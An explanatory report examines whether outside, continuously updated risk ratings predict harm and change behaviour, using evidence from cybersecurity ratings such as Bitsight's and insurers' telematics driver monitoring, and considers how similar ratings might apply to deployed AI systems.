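# Do external, continuous risk ratings of deployed AI systems predict harm and change developer behaviour?

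## What external risk ratings are and what they are asked to do

An external risk rating is a score that an outside party gives a company or system, based mostly on what it can observe without the rated party's help. The rating is continuous if the rater updates it as new observations come in, often daily. The best-known similar rating is the credit score, which uses missed payments and existing debts to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Security firms now score companies similarly on how well they protect their computers, and car insurers score drivers on how they brake and when they drive. Insurers, business groups and start-ups have begun to propose or sell similar ratings for artificial intelligence.

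The case for such ratings rests on the claims that a bad score predicts harm and that being rated makes people and companies behave more safely. Hardly anyone has tested either claim on AI systems. Most of the usable evidence comes from cybersecurity and driving, where researchers could count breaches and crashes. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how the scores are produced.

### How a security rating is made

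Security ratings are "outside-in", meaning they use signals visible from outside a company, such as internet scans, rather than its internal records. *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, which the ratings firm SecurityScorecard produced with the insurance broking group Marsh McLennan, summarises the method as mapping a company's digital assets, observing events and settings on them, and assigning scores. Bitsight (2026), a competitor of SecurityScorecard, describes its version of each step in more detail.

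The map consists of the internet addresses and domain names that a company alone owns. Bitsight assembles it from public registries and its own techniques, and updates it as companies buy, sell and move machines. Some observations come from sensors around the internet that pick up traffic from infected machines, such as those in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Bitsight also sends servers harmless probes, which do not try to break in, to learn which entry points are open, which software versions are running and whether any publicly known security flaws remain.

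Bitsight then sorts its findings into 26 "risk vectors", each covering one area of security, and adjusts each for company size, because two infected machines are a worse sign in a firm of two people than in a firm of 100,000. For each vector, it ranks the company against all the others it rates and gives the top tenth an A. The overall rating is a weighted sum of the vectors. Signs of infection carry 26% of the weight, "diligence" (such as patching, encryption and email settings) 71.5%, and risky file-sharing by employees 2.5%. Bitsight places the result on a scale from 250 to 900, where higher is safer, though actual scores in January 2026 ran from 300 to 820. It rounds the score down to the nearest ten, then subtracts points for past breaches, with the deduction shrinking as a breach gets older.

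Those weights date from July 2026. *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* (Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang, 2026) reports that the company moved one percentage point from infections to a protection against forged email. It also replaced its measure of patching speed, worth a fifth of the rating, with one that puts more weight on severe vulnerabilities. Bitsight revises the formula every year, which makes it harder to keep a 500 last year roughly equivalent to a 500 today, as the company also wants to do.

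Old findings also affect Bitsight's score. An infection lowers it most on the day it occurs and gradually less after that, for the same reason that an insurer considers a driver's past accidents. Closing a port raises the score as soon as Bitsight can confirm the change, but a setting that it cannot recheck continues to count for 60 days.

Because Bitsight's scores rank companies against each other, they barely move if a new strain of malware infects companies everywhere. Bitsight intends this, and it suits a buyer choosing between two suppliers, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to know whether security as a whole is improving. Bitsight also rates companies from the outside, so it generally cannot see how a company has set up its internal network, or what other defences might make an exposed fault harmless. The research firm Forrester (2024) says a rating is not a quantitative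 measure of risk, only "a score based on security indicators that correlate with risk". A score of 620 cannot be read as a probability until somebody compares past scores with a harm record, meaning data on the losses or incidents that followed.

### How a telematics programme turns driving into a premium

Telematics uses a plug-in device or a phone to record how someone drives, often to set an insurance premium. According to NAIC's *Telematics*, a briefing from the association of US state insurance regulators, the first programmes appeared in the late 1990s and gave discounts for low mileage. Later programmes also took into account how and when people drove.

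*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) describes how American car insurers ordinarily set a premium. The insurer multiplies a base rate for the state and date by factors for the driver, the car, the location, the driver's past record and the coverage, then adds a markup and fees. With a base rate of $200, a driver factor of 1.5, every other factor at 1 and $20 of fees, the premium is $320. In the monitoring programme the paper studies, new customers who opt in drive with a device for roughly 100 to 150 days, and the result changes their renewal price. Across several large insurers, the best drivers can earn discounts of up to 20–50%, and the worst can face surcharges of up to 5–20%. A 15% discount would lower the $320 premium to $272, and a 10% surcharge would raise it to $352.

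Programmes differ in what they record. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* lists hard brakes (a loss of about seven miles per hour or more within a second), fast starts, minutes driven, minutes driven between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, how regular the trips are and, for customers who use the phone app, handheld phone use. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2023) examines a programme that gives each trip four sub-scores from 0 to 100, for phone use, speeding, risky manoeuvres and context such as night or rush-hour driving. The insurer averages these using weights it chooses. A driver with 90 for phone use, 60 for speeding, 80 for manoeuvres and 70 for context scores 75 if the weights are equal, but 68 if the insurer puts 60% on speeding, 20% on manoeuvres and 10% on each of the others. Customers can seldom check how their scores are calculated.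 *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, from Consumers' Checkbook, compared insurers' websites and found vague accounts of what they track and even less on how they judge it.

Claims data support the choice of indicators. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) links night driving, harsh braking and high top speeds to more claims in one large European insurer's records. Claims also rose with distance, but less than proportionally, so a flat charge per mile would overcharge people who drive a lot.

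Bitsight rates companies' security whether or not they consent, whereas most drivers monitored by telematics have volunteered and know that the device is there.

### What a comparable rating of AI systems would be

A deployed AI system is a model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and permissions people use it with. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or business. One company can be both, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also counts companies that have never trained a model of their own as deployers. A rating should apply to the deployed system rather than the model alone, because the same model can do little damage if it only tells customers the opening hours but can lose money for hours if it is able to issue refunds.

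A rating modelled on Bitsight's would start with a list of the AI systems that a company runs. The rater would query them from outside, observe their behaviour, collect public reports of their failures and combine these findings into a weighted score. It would repeat the process whenever the model, the instructions or the tools changed. Compiling the list is difficult because an AI agent that processes invoices inside a company may leave no trace outside it, whereas internet addresses are recorded in registries. Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026) describes a tool for insurers from the cyber-risk firm KYND that looks for AI on company websites, where outsiders can see it.

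Several existing kinds of assessment resemble external risk ratings but work differently. A pre-release test examines one version of a model, usually before anyone has connected it to a particular business. A company's own report contains only what the company chose to include. Insurers' questionnaires also depend on what the company chooses to report, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) stresses that they assess the technology only once a year, though it changes much faster.

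An audit goes deeper than any outside scan because the auditor can read internal documents and interview staff, but the company has to grant that access. In the draft audit opinion in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the lowest of the four grades is for inadequate access to carry out the evaluation. Official frameworks in the United States and the European Union already call for independent outside assessors in some circumstances. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little agreement on what those assessors should examine or how they should disclose it.

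In practice the categories overlap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends frequent benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), with rewards for policyholders who share summary scores. This testing is continuous but depends on the policyholder's consent, so it resembles telematics more than Bitsight. GARP, a risk managers' association, describes the AIQ Score, which grades how a company governs its AI rather than how its AI systems behave.

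### Predicting harm and changing conduct

A rating can predict harm without changing developer behaviour, and the reverse is also possible. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, each has a customer-service chatbot that can issue refunds. In a normal year, 60 of them lose money to customers who talk the chatbot into refunds they aren't owed. Two raters each sort the companies into a low band and a high band, with 500 companies in each. Rater A tests how easily each chatbot gives way under pressure. Rater B grades how well each company's website describes its AI policy, which has nothing to do with refunds.

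A sends out its scores, and the companies file them and do nothing. But the attention around B's launch leads every company to have an employee approve each refund, and losses halve.

| Companies with losses in a year | Low band (500) | High band (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, before scores go out | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater A, after | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater B, before scores go out | 30 | 30 | 60 |
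| Rater B, after | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Rating A predicts harm but doesn't prevent it, while B prevents 30 losses without predicting any. Suppose that A's low-rated companies had instead responded to their scores by fixing their chatbots, so that only 10 of them suffered losses the next year. Both bands would then have 10 companies with losses, and a researcher who looked only at that year would conclude that A's rating was worthless, even though it had prevented 40 losses. A test of prediction therefore has to allow for what companies did after they saw their scores.

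The base rate is the share of all rated parties that suffer the harm in a given period. In this example, it is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Real base rates can be lower. The rate was 3.1% in the data that SecurityScorecard and Marsh McLennan combined, which covered about 12,000 organisations and focused on 2019 to 2021. With so few incidents, the two companies needed several years of data to see any signal.

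Relative risk is the harm rate in one group divided by the rate in another. A's low band has a rate of 10% and its high band 2%, so the relative risk is 5. It would also be 5 if the rates were 10 and 2 in a million, so relative risk is hard to interpret without the base rate.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen party that suffered harm as riskier than one that did not; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Pairing each of the 60 companies that lost money with each of the 940 that did not gives 56,400 pairs. Rater A puts the company that lost money in the worse band in 24,500 pairs and the other company in the worse band in 4,500. The remaining 27,400 pairs are ties and count half. Although A's rating has a relative risk of 5, its AUC is 68%, closer to guessing than to perfect, and nine in ten of its low-rated companies had no loss.

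A confounder affects both the score and the harm, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose that, whatever their rating, 10% of large companies and 2% of small ones suffer losses. If large companies make up 80% of the low band but only 20% of the high band, the loss rate will be 8.4% in the low band and 3.6% in the high band. That is a relative risk of 2.3, due entirely to company size.

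A fair test of the ratings has to compare companies of similar size, because incident rates and ratings both vary with size. In SecurityScorecard's study, organisations with revenue above $1 billion had incidents at a rate of 9.9%, against 1.6% for those below $100 million. Bitsight adjusts its ratings for size, yet IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) found that the largest listed companies in developed Europe still averaged 605 and the smallest 667.

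Rated or monitored parties can do better than others for two reasons. The selection effect is the part of the difference that arises because safer parties choose to take part. The incentive effect is the part that arises because rating or monitoring makes the same party behave more safely. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary drivers make 100 claims a year and 1,000 monitored volunteers make 60. If the volunteers would have made 80 claims without monitoring, selection accounts for 20 of the 40 fewer claims and incentive for the other 20. Nobody observes the figure of 80, and most of the work in this field goes into estimating it. Jin and Vasserman found both effects among one American insurer's customers.

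### Who wants such ratings

Insurers want ratings to help them decide whom to cover and at what price, and for that purpose the ratings only need to predict harm. An insurer benefits if it keeps careful customers and careless ones go elsewhere, even though the total harm stays the same. Insurers also gain when their policyholders improve. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan their clients continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and urges AI insurers to monitor from the start. Trout works for a start-up in that market, which is a reason to discount the enthusiasm somewhat.

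Corporate buyers want help choosing suppliers and approving AI models for use, which is the stated purpose of the public model scorecards from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body. Buyers may not keep wanting a single number, however. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) predicts that security ratings will lose influence to more detailed information on what to fix.

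A regulator could use a rating that predicts harm to decide where to send its inspectors. If it wants the rating to replace a rule, it needs evidence that conduct changes and total harm falls. The public could use ratings to choose between products and put pressure on the worst companies, but only if the ratings are visible to them. Bitsight does not publicise individual companies' ratings and forbids its customers to do so.

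## Testing whether security ratings predict breaches

Testing whether ratings predict breaches requires ratings from one date and a record of breaches from the months that follow. Old ratings are easy to get because the raters keep them, but breach records are harder to get because companies have good reasons to say little about successful attacks. Insurance claims provide some of the missing records, since a company has to report an attack if it wants its insurer to pay for it.

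### Ratings compared with insurance claims

The most direct test of a commercial rating is Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022). Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations, of which about 12,000 had bought cyber insurance through the broker. These gave almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year) between 2018 and 2021. An incident was a malicious attack, such as ransomware or a data breach, that led to an insurance notification or claim. The incident rate was 2.35%, or roughly 370 incidents.

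The analysts took each company's rating at the start of a year and counted its incidents during that year. The order matters because Bitsight deducts points for breaches, so a rating taken afterwards would partly reflect the event it was supposed to predict. Companies with worse ratings had more incidents:

| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Risk relative to the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
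| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

Incident risk hardly varies among companies rated above 700 and rises mostly below 650. Marsh McLennan doesn't give the incident rate for each band, but the top band had the lowest risk, so its rate can't have been higher than the average of 2.35%. The bottom band's rate was at most 4.8 times that, or 11.3%, so at least 88% of the worst-rated companies had no recorded incident that year.

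Relative risks depend on where the analyst draws the bands, so Marsh McLennan also calculated a rank-biserial correlation, which compares how victims and non-victims rank on a score. It is 0 if the score is useless and −1 if every victim scored worse than every non-victim. It can be converted into an AUC, so a correlation of −0.2 is equivalent to an AUC of 60%.

On this measure the overall rating came fifth among Bitsight's own analytics, behind the grades for patching speed, outdated desktop software, unwanted programs and outdated mobile software. An insurer would have ranked its customers more accurately by the patching grade alone than by the overall rating. The overall rating did worse because its weighting gave less influence to the most predictive grades than to some weaker ones.

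Between some neighbouring grades, risk fell as the grade got worse. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance and merged those grades. Chance is a reasonable explanation with only about 370 incidents spread across five grades, but merging grades after seeing the results makes the published pattern look smoother than the underlying data.

Publicity for the study cited the number of companies with ratings, which was about 30 times the number in the test. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* reported an analysis of security data on 365,000 organisations, and another Marsh McLennan publication described an analysis of 365,000 companies' events and claims. The companies left out of the test had no matching insurance record, so they couldn't contribute to the result.

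### Forecasts from public data

Academic researchers had already tried to forecast breaches without help from insurers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) collected 258 signals about each organisation's network, all measured from outside it. Five measured misconfiguration, such as the share of the organisation's web certificates that browsers do not trust. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of its internet addresses on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks. The researchers derived 72 more from those counts to describe how often, and for how long, the counts were high. The last signal was the organisation's total number of internet addresses.

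They matched the signals to more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees into a risk score, on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted incidents that came after its training data.

Turning a risk score into an alarm requires a threshold. At one threshold, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident (the true positive rate) and 10% of those that did not (the false positive rate). A stricter threshold gave 80% and 5%. These figures are for incidents in the following month, but on the largest set of incidents, performance held up over windows of up to a year. Among the blacklist signals, the length and frequency of bad periods mattered about twice as much as their size.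 Liu and colleagues took length and frequency as signs of how quickly an organisation cleans up after trouble.

The comparison group probably made breaches too easy to predict. The researchers drew their non-victims at random from 2.9 million registered sets of internet addresses. Many of these presumably belong to organisations so small or obscure that nobody would have reported a breach.

Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, found this problem when they rebuilt the method with more than ten times as many incidents. A crude model that used only the words in an organisation's name separated victims from non-victims with an AUC of 81.5%. "Hospital" and "university" pointed to victims and "Beijing" to non-victims, largely because of differences in which organisations get attacked and which attacks get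 reported. To make the test harder, the researchers then chose non-victims whose names resembled those of victims, and added organisations that had suffered an incident at another time, at least a year away.

On the harder test, the rebuilt model had an AUC of 74.4% for incidents within 30 days. Replacing the random forest with a neural network raised it to 77.5%. Liu and colleagues' model has an AUC of 90% if it is treated as a yes-or-no alarm with a 90% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate. Some of the drop may come from messier data, since Liu and colleagues matched incidents to networks by hand and Fesenko and colleagues had to automate the matching. But the result for names suggests that the earlier model did well partly because it could tell newsworthy organisations from obscure ones.

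Even the 77.5% figure is uncertain, because Fesenko and colleagues measured misconfiguration only once, in December 2024. Their test incidents are from 2024 and 2025, and many of the training incidents are older. The "forecast" of an attack in March 2024 therefore relies partly on the state of the network nine months later. This could make the figure too high or too low, because some victims will have fixed their misconfigurations after the attack and others will not. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using misconfiguration data from before their incidents. The blacklist data used by Fesenko and colleagues also avoid it, because they are daily records going back to January 2019.

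Fesenko and colleagues also tested forecasts a year ahead, but the sentence that gives the result is garbled. It most likely reports an AUC of 77.3% for network data alone, 70.2% for news coverage alone and 78.6% for the two together. The incidents in this test happened in 2023 and 2024, so nearly all came before the misconfiguration data. The 77.3% is therefore poor evidence that anyone can forecast a breach a year ahead from the outside.

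### A hospital compared with itself

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) uses Bitsight ratings from 2014 to 2019 for 257 American hospitals that had reported a breach and 331 similar hospitals that had not. Its statistical model compares each hospital with itself in other years. Ownership, teaching status and size seldom change much in five years, so they can't easily explain a link between a hospital's rating and its breaches. To keep a breach from affecting the rating, Choi and Johnson replaced the ratings for the month of the breach and the following year with the rating from the month before the breach.

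Each extra point on the rating was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, and 50 extra points with about 26% lower odds. The result is statistically significant and has fewer alternative explanations than a comparison between different companies. It could still reflect something else that changed at the same time, such as a new management team that improved both the rating and staff training.

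Choi and Johnson also give predicted chances of a breach within a year: 49% for a hospital rated 300 and 38% for one rated 400. These aren't usable as real-world probabilities because they built their sample so that nearly half of the hospitals had a breach. They started from a list of about 4,800 hospitals, and 257 breaches among that many over six years is slightly less than 1% a year. The predictions are also very imprecise. At a rating of 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 74%, and from 450 upwards it includes zero.

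### What an alarm is worth

A model that catches 90% of victims may not be reliable enough to act on if the base rate of incidents is low. The following table applies Liu and colleagues' 90% true positive rate and 10% false positive rate to 10,000 companies with the 2.35% annual incident rate that Marsh McLennan found.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident within the year | 212 | 23 | 235 |
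| No incident | 977 | 8,788 | 9,765 |
| Total | 1,189 | 8,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,189 companies with an alarm, 212 (18%) have an incident, and the other 82% are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are so many more non-victims than victims that flagging 10% of non-victims produces far more alarms than flagging 90% of victims.

The share of alarms that are correct falls quickly as the harm gets rarer or the forecast window gets shorter. If incidents are spread evenly over the year, about 0.2% of companies have one in any given month, and less than 2% of monthly alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The share is also lower for a weaker model. Suppose a model has an AUC of 75%, close to what Fesenko and colleagues found, and the scores of victims and non-victims follow bell curves of equal width. If it flags 10% of non-victims, it will catch only about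 37% of victims, and 8% of its yearly alarms will be correct.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. Liu and colleagues point out that victims made up less than 1% of the population they studied, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been more than 99% accurate.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful to insurers and inspectors. If every incident in the table costs $100,000, an insurer should expect to pay about $17,800 a year for each company with an alarm and about $260 for each of the others. It can charge the 1,189 companies with alarms more as a group without knowing which of them will have an incident. An inspector who visited all 1,189 would reach 212 future victims, compared with about 28 from visiting the same number of companies at random.

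The alarm is much less useful to a buyer deciding whether to drop one supplier, because it will probably be wrong about that supplier. It may justify a phone call or a request for documents, which waste little effort if the supplier turns out to be fine. It doesn't justify ending a contract unless replacing the supplier is cheap or a breach would be ruinous.

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) tests Bitsight's scan data against real insurance claims. Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), combined the scan data with its own records on more than 62,000 companies, which had made over 1,000 sizeable claims. When a model ranked the companies by risk using only the scan data, the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the best fifth. Adding company data such as revenue, industry and country raised the ratio to 6.93. Gallagher Re estimated that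 an insurer that dropped the worst fifth would have reduced its loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, by 16.35%. This would benefit only the insurer, unless losing cover led the dropped companies to improve their security.

In Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), the scan-based model could pick out the worst 20% of risks but struggled to tell the remaining 80% apart. The 2024 study found the same. This fits the Marsh McLennan table, which is flat among the highest ratings, so a customer learns almost nothing from the difference between a supplier rated 720 and one rated 780.

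Rare events also make the models unstable. Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter (2022) estimated in *External Scanning for Insurance*, a presentation on Gallagher Re's first study, that around 5% of firms have a loss in a given year. They warned that so few claims made it hard to build a stable model. Of the 33 insurers they surveyed, 31 were already using scan data in some way.

### Company size and attackers' interest

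A rating could correlate with breaches without measuring security. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on cyber risk, offers a causal model that helps to distinguish the possible explanations for such a correlation. In the model, the harm a company suffers depends on its security, the threat it faces and its exposure, meaning how much of it attackers can reach. Researchers cannot observe any of these directly, so they rely on indicators, such as patching speed for security or the number of internet addresses for exposure.

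A study that ignores differences in threat can make better security look harmful. Suppose a bank faces 20 serious attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of succeeding, while a florist faces one attack with a 10% chance. Each attack is five times less likely to succeed against the bank, yet the bank's chance of a breach that year is 33% and the florist's is 10%. Across many such banks and florists, better security would go with more breaches. Woods and Böhme show that simple comparisons in the literature produce such results, linking higher security spending and even software updates to more compromises. When studies account for threat and exposure, security indicators do help explain who gets compromised, especially when studies combine several indicators.

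Company size is the most obvious alternative to the ratings as a predictor of breaches, since a large company has more machines, more staff who might open a malicious email and more money to steal. Gallagher Re's 2023 study found that revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in the scan data. In its 2024 study, revenue was still the strongest predictor, followed by the number of internet addresses. Both measure a company's size rather than how well it is defended.

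*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real outcomes. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains that a host managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, such as phishing sites. Tens of security indicators together explained only 3% more.

The Marsh McLennan study reports no adjustment for revenue or industry, and large listed companies tend to have lower ratings despite Bitsight's correction for size, so size could explain some of the gap between the bands. It probably can't explain all of it. In SecurityScorecard's study, the incident rates were 9.9% for large companies and 1.6% for small ones. If every company had one of those two rates, size alone could produce a relative risk of 4.8 with large companies making up 73% of the bottom band and none of the top one.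 If just 5% of the top band were large, the bottom band would have to be 97% large. Ratings don't vary nearly enough with size for that. Size could easily explain the smaller relative risk of 1.5 in the 650–700 band.

Two other results support this. Gallagher Re's models predicted claims better with scan data and company data together than with either alone, so the scans must add information that revenue and industry leave out. Choi and Johnson compared each hospital with itself, which removes most of the influence of size.

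Attackers' motives are harder to adjust for, because they leave few traces in a network scan. Fesenko and colleagues tried to capture them with news articles and podcasts about each organisation, its industry and its country. Adding this news to the network data raised the AUC for 30-day predictions from 77.5% to 81.3%. News alone predicted attacks by governments and activists better than attacks by ordinary criminals, who are less selective about their victims. A rating built only from scans misses this part of the risk, even if it measures a company's defences well.

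Another confounder, the general quality of a company's management, can help ratings predict breaches. A well-run company is likely to do many things right, most of them invisible from outside, so the practices a rater can see may indicate those it can't. Woods and Seymour give an example from research on ransomware. Organisations that required a second proof of identity at login paid the ransom in 69% of cases, against 81% for those that did not. A login check does not restore locked files, so it was probably a sign of better management in general. Liu and colleagues similarly assumed that their misconfiguration signals were symptoms of poor upkeep rather than the weaknesses attackers use to get in.

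A symptom of poor security is good enough for predicting breaches. It is less useful as advice, because a company that fixes only the symptom will improve its score without reducing its risk. Companies can also easily manipulate their ratings this way.

### Security that follows a breach

Reverse causation is a further problem. Companies often buy security after an attack, so a survey taken at one moment will find many well-protected companies that were recently breached. A company that spends heavily on security after a breach may also earn a better rating while remaining an attractive target, which makes the rating look less predictive than it is. Bitsight's deductions for past breaches have the opposite effect if companies with one breach tend to have another. Marsh McLennan used ratings from the start of the year, which removes the influence of that year's incidents but not of earlier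 ones.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to get around this with a compulsory survey that Israel's statistics bureau carried out in 2020 and 2021. It asked firms which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had had to deal with an attack in the past 12 months. Of the 993 firms analysed, 46% had. In a simple regression, each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident.

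To find out what the measures do, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much security a firm has but has no other connection to whether it gets attacked. A lottery that handed out free security software would be ideal. Winners would have more security than losers only by luck, so any difference in their later incidents would have to come from the software.

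Israel had no such lottery, but its government had published security guidance in June 2017. The researchers instead used each firm's answer on whether it had fully implemented that guidance. Firms that had done so probably put their measures in place well before the 12 months the survey asked about.

Firms that had fully implemented the guidance used 15.8 measures on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The other firms used 14.7 measures, and 49% had an incident. Using 1.1 more measures therefore went with an incident rate 7 percentage points lower, which gives a rough estimate of 6 points per measure. After adjusting for revenue, number of employees, industry and internet use, Gandal and colleagues estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per measure. This reversed the sign of the earlier result, so security now appeared to prevent incidents. For large firms that relied on online sales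 and cloud services, adopting six basic measures, including strong passwords and up-to-date software, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

The estimate is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.09, and the method depends on a valid instrument. Firms chose whether to implement the guidance, so it was not randomly assigned. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only through the security measures a firm adopts. That is a strong assumption, since vigilant firms may also hire more careful people or respond faster to warnings. The researchers acknowledge that the instrument may be imperfect because some firms may have followed the guidance after an attack. They calculate that this would make the true benefit larger than their estimate.

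The survey's definition of an incident was also broad enough to include failed attempts that somebody had to deal with. Only about one in ten of the affected firms reported any harm.

The study supports an assumption that ratings depend on, which is that better security leads to fewer incidents once threat and timing are taken into account. It used firms' own accounts of their security, so it can't show whether an outside scan would have measured the same thing. It also doesn't show that a score would lead anyone to adopt the six measures. Trials in which researchers gave companies their scores or published them address that question.

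### Missing incidents and misplaced addresses

These tests all depend on someone noticing an attack and recording it. A company with good monitoring will find intrusions that a careless one misses. If companies with good monitoring also tend to have good ratings, the harm record will make highly rated companies look worse than they are, and the tests will underestimate how well ratings predict breaches. The record also omits some breaches that were noticed. A company may not tell its insurer about a loss it would have to pay for itself, and the American health department publishes only breaches that affect at least 500 people.

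Liu and colleagues considered breaches to be vastly under-reported, so some of their "non-victims" had probably been victims. When they moved random victims into the much larger group of non-victims, their results didn't change, but real under-reporting isn't random. Fesenko and colleagues got an AUC of 81.5% from names alone, which shows how well a model can score by learning which kinds of organisation appear in the record.

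A rater can also attribute an accurate observation to the wrong company. When hackers defaced the city website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues traced the site to Linode, a cloud company that hosted many other customers. They couldn't separate the city's machines from the rest, so they treated Linode's entire network as the victim. They kept such cases because excluding them would have left too few incidents to study.

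Automated matching has different faults. Fesenko and colleagues checked 148 of their matches by hand and found that 133 (about 90%) were right. Their software confused the Belarusian police with the Bangladeshi police, for example, and the University of Utah with Utah State University, an error that affected more than half a million internet addresses. Random errors like these usually weaken the link between scores and incidents, so they don't explain why the ratings predict incidents. They matter more to individual companies, which may lose business because of another organisation's infected computers.

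Bitsight maps some companies automatically and others with additional work by its staff. Gallagher Re's 2024 study found that, at every level of revenue, the companies Bitsight's staff had worked on were more likely to make a claim. Gallagher Re doesn't explain why. Bitsight may put more effort into companies its customers ask about, and these may also be the ones that interest attackers. Because the rater's own working methods predicted claims, it is risky to assume that a rater measures all companies in the same way.

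### Who does the testing

Most of those who have tested security ratings have some stake in the result. Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance, and its paper advises readers to focus on Bitsight's measures. Gallagher Re presented its 2023 study as independent of any vendor, but the study used Bitsight's data. Gallagher Re had already formed a partnership with Bitsight, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights*, and it sells insurers a tool based on the research. Johnson, of the hospital study, was an early adviser to Bitsight and holds options in the company. Two of Liu's co-authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, which sold risk ratings.

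These interests don't make the findings false. Both brokers analysed the data without giving Bitsight access to their claims records, and Choi and Johnson disclosed the options and received no money from Bitsight for the study. The bigger worry is that studies with unfavourable results may never have been published. Woods and Seymour note that a vendor is unlikely to publish evidence that its product doesn't work, and 11 of the 18 studies in their review came from industry. They also found that the industry papers often omit details of their methods, which makes the results hard to check.

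Findings unfavourable to the raters are more convincing for this reason. Marsh McLennan reported that Bitsight's overall rating did worse than four of its components. In a 2023 study, Gallagher Re compared five vendors' scores and found that they often disagreed about which companies were risky. It concluded that vendors often gave weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. When two scores for a company conflict, at most one can be right, so a study that validates one vendor's rating is little evidence that another vendor's rating is accurate.

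In *For Good Measure*, a column in the magazine of the computing association USENIX, Geer and Crabtree (2019) objected to using external scans as a stand-in for a company's overall security and to "tenuous correlations to poorly sampled breach or loss events". Crabtree runs a company that sells risk-management technology, so critics of the ratings can have commercial interests too. The later studies partly address the second objection, because they use far more incidents and several draw on insurance claims. They don't address the first, since an external scan still can't show what happens inside a network.

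Bitsight responded to its fifth place by promising to change its weights, guided partly by the Marsh McLennan study. This is sensible, but a formula adjusted to fit the claims of 2018 to 2021 will do well on those claims, so only later ones can test it. Bitsight also has to update the formula as attackers change their methods. Gallagher Re suggests that signs of botnet infection might have predicted claims well in 2016 and 2017, but they added nothing to its model a few years later.

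Bitsight has been less careful in its marketing. Gallagher Re found that *certain* data on companies' dependence on outside suppliers, such as cloud services, could predict claims. Bitsight's summary of the finding described such data as "highly predictive of claims".

Forrester, which evaluates these products for corporate buyers, has judged them mainly by whether they help customers act. In 2021 its analyst thought the market was not ready for large companies, because the platforms produced plenty of data but couldn't turn it into action. In 2026 the same analyst found that this limitation had become "indisputably clear" and that scans need to be combined with detailed information about current attackers. These judgments concern usefulness, so they don't contradict the evidence that ratings predict claims across a large group. Forrester also found that customers increasingly use the products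 to monitor their suppliers, and much less to monitor themselves. The predictive evidence is weakest where this means judging suppliers one at a time.

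## Telling selection from incentive in voluntary driver monitoring

Car insurance is a good setting for testing whether monitoring changes conduct, because many customers agree to let the insurer record their driving, and the insurer knows who later makes a claim. Comparing their claims with everyone else's can't show whether monitoring changed how they drive, because they chose to take part, and people who already drive gently gain the most from a discount for gentle driving.

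Monitoring can also attract higher-risk drivers. *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) studied 135,540 new customers of a large American insurer, about 30% of whom accepted monitoring. Those who accepted were 39 years old on average, compared with 49 for the rest, and had worse conventional risk scores. From age and risk scores alone, an insurer would expect the volunteers to make more claims.

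Let N be the average number of claims among drivers who decline monitoring, V₁ the number that volunteers make while monitored, and V₀ the number that the same volunteers would have made without it. The gap between the groups is then:

N − V₁ = (N − V₀) + (V₀ − V₁)

The first bracket is the selection effect and the second is the incentive effect. If the volunteers were naturally worse drivers but improved a great deal under monitoring, V₀ would be higher than N and the selection effect would be negative. An insurer can measure N and V₁ but not V₀, so it can't separate the two effects. The same problem would arise with any AI rating that developers are free to decline.

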